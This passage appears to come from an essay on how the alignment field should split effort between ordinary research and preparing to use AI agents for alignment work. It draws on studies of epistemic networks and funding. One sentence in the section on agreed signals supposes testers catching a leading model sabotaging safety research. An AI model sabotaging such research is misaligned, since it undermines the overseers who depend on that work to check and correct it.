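Something similar happened in research on stomach ulcers. In 1954, a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and reported that no bacteria lived there. He had worked carefully and his colleagues had good reason to believe him, so most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers and concentrated on stomach acid. But Palmer had used a stain that doesn't show the responsible species well. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall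 eventually won a Nobel Prize for discovering their role in ulcers.

The alignment field could give up on automated researchers in the same way. Most no-window research produces little evidence about whether AI can safely do alignment research, just as using the familiar treatment reveals little about the new one. Teams that prepare for a window by working with AI agents do produce such evidence. If all these teams stopped because of a few disappointing experiments, the field would have trouble discovering that later models had become good enough. AI companies would probably keep testing their own models, but outsiders would depend on what the companies chose to publish.

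Zollman simulated groups of up to about a dozen researchers with different patterns of communication. Groups in which everyone saw everyone else's results reached a conclusion fastest, but they were right less often than groups arranged in a ring, where each person saw only two neighbours' results.

Zollman's simulations are not a good reason for alignment researchers to talk to each other less. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) repeated them with a wider range of numbers. Zollman had assumed that one option worked 50% of the time and the other 50.1%. When the better option worked 51% of the time, the ring's advantage fell to about 2%, and at 53% it vanished. Less communication helped only when learning was especially hard, with few researchers, little data and a small difference between the options.

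Evidence about automation windows is scarce, so alignment might be one of the hard cases. But Rosenstock and colleagues argue that communities usually can't tell which case they are in, and that there are always better ways to keep exploring than communicating less. They do agree with Zollman that it helps a group to keep exploring several options for a while before settling on one. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many methods of improving group decisions work this way. An alignment field could share all its results and still pay some people to continue with an option that most of their colleagues doubt.

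### Specialising by fit

Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that institutions inside and outside science help shape how researchers divide their work. A field therefore doesn't have to leave that division to ambition and chance.

The simplest method is for people to specialise in what they do best, as Ord and Delaney both recommend for timelines. At the example's 80 to 20 split, a unit of effort is worth the same on both sides, so anyone even slightly better at window preparation should do that. At 60 to 40, they should do it only if they are more than 1.6 times as good at preparation as at no-window work. At 95 to 5, someone only half as good at preparation should still choose it. A former operations manager might therefore be right to prepare for a window while a specialist in detecting deception is right not to, even if they agree about how likely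 a window is.

The weakness of this method is that people's abilities reflect what the field has trained them to do. If it has spent ten years teaching people to run interpretability experiments, most of them will fit that work best, and few will seem suited to directing large numbers of agents because hardly anyone has had the chance to try. People may also overestimate their fit for work their friends admire. And if nobody suits an important job, specialising by fit will leave it unfilled.

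### Funders who can see the whole field

Funders can look for such gaps because they see many projects at once. A funder who thinks the field should split its effort 80 to 20 between no-window work and window preparation should aim for that split in the field's total, even if that means dividing its own grants differently. If it controls 30 of the field's 100 units and everyone else has put the other 70 into no-window work, it should spend 20 of its 30 units on window preparation. If the others had already put 20 units into preparation, the funder should spend all 30 of its units on no-window work.

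This requires funders to tell each other their plans. If two funders notice the same gap of 20 units and both fill it, preparation gets 40 units instead of 20. If a funder publishes only its finished grants, the others learn its plans too late.

In *Herding and the quest for credit*, Strevens notes that funders such as the US National Science Foundation start programmes in neglected areas and influence where junior researchers can find posts. But he considers their power tiny compared with that of an imaginary planner who could assign every scientist to a project. Philanthropic funding for alignment is more concentrated, so one large funder might have more influence there, though it still couldn't direct the staff of AI companies.

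Concentrated funding also makes mistakes more damaging, because researchers who disagree with the main funder may have to change jobs. A funder could protect against its own errors by reserving perhaps 5% of its grants for people who disagree with its main view and letting someone else choose the recipients.

### Small standing teams

A field that mostly works on no-window problems could permanently assign a few teams to window preparation. In the example, five units recovered most of the loss from a full tilt. Five per cent of the field's roughly 600 full-time technical staff would be about 30 people. They could keep a basic monitoring pipeline working, maintain a short list of projects for AI agents, and test both on each new model. If a window opened, they could show others what to do.

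Kitcher's critical mass is a reason to put these people in a few teams instead of scattering them across thirty organisations. But colleagues in one office tend to make the same mistakes. Three teams of ten might be a sensible compromise if ten people are enough to do something useful. If they aren't, the field could fund all three teams for years and get nothing from them.

Standing teams also have trouble staying good. Ambitious people may not want to prepare for something that might never happen, especially if their colleagues get more credit for other work. And after several years, a team has an incentive to say that a window is likely. Kitcher thought it was good for chemistry that Joseph Priestley and a few others kept defending the phlogiston theory, but it would have been wasteful for half of all chemists to join them, or for anyone to continue forever. The teams therefore need outside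 reviewers and a date on which the field decides whether to keep them.

Thirty people also can't train everyone at once. If each could teach two newcomers in three months, the field would have 90 trained people after those three months, which might be too few and too late for a six-month window.

### Agreed signals for moving effort

People could also agree beforehand on what evidence would make them change their work. For example, outside researchers might repeat ten randomly chosen studies by AI agents. If at least eight gave the same result, the field would move some effort to window preparation. If testers caught a leading model sabotaging safety research, it would move some back. Agreeing early makes it harder for people to explain away evidence that threatens their own projects.

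New evidence could justify large shifts in effort. If the probability of no window fell from 0.4 to 0.2, the best split in the example would change from 80/20 to 36/64. A field that kept the old split would get 8.9 out of a possible 10.0.

But moving 44 units could be difficult. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) compared the subjects that high-energy physicists worked on in 2000–2009 and 2015–2019. The physicists largely changed subjects along the paths that required the least new learning. The study assumes that each additional move takes the same effort, but notes that in practice each takes more as less suitable people have to switch. In alignment, the first ten moves might therefore be easy and the next thirty very hard. Giving some people a few weeks of practice in the other kind of work every year could make the moves easier.

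Signals of an automation window may also come too late, because the clearest one appears only once the window has opened. Earlier signals are less reliable, and a company might take months to report that its agents had become useful for alignment research.

The agreement also has to limit how many people move. At 95 to 5, preparation looks better to everyone, but only 15 units should switch. If people respond to the signal separately, they could leave too few working on no-window problems. The agreement could list volunteers in order, so that the first fifteen move and the rest wait for the next signal. Volunteers can still change their minds, and the best-suited ones may be in the middle of projects that nobody else can finish.
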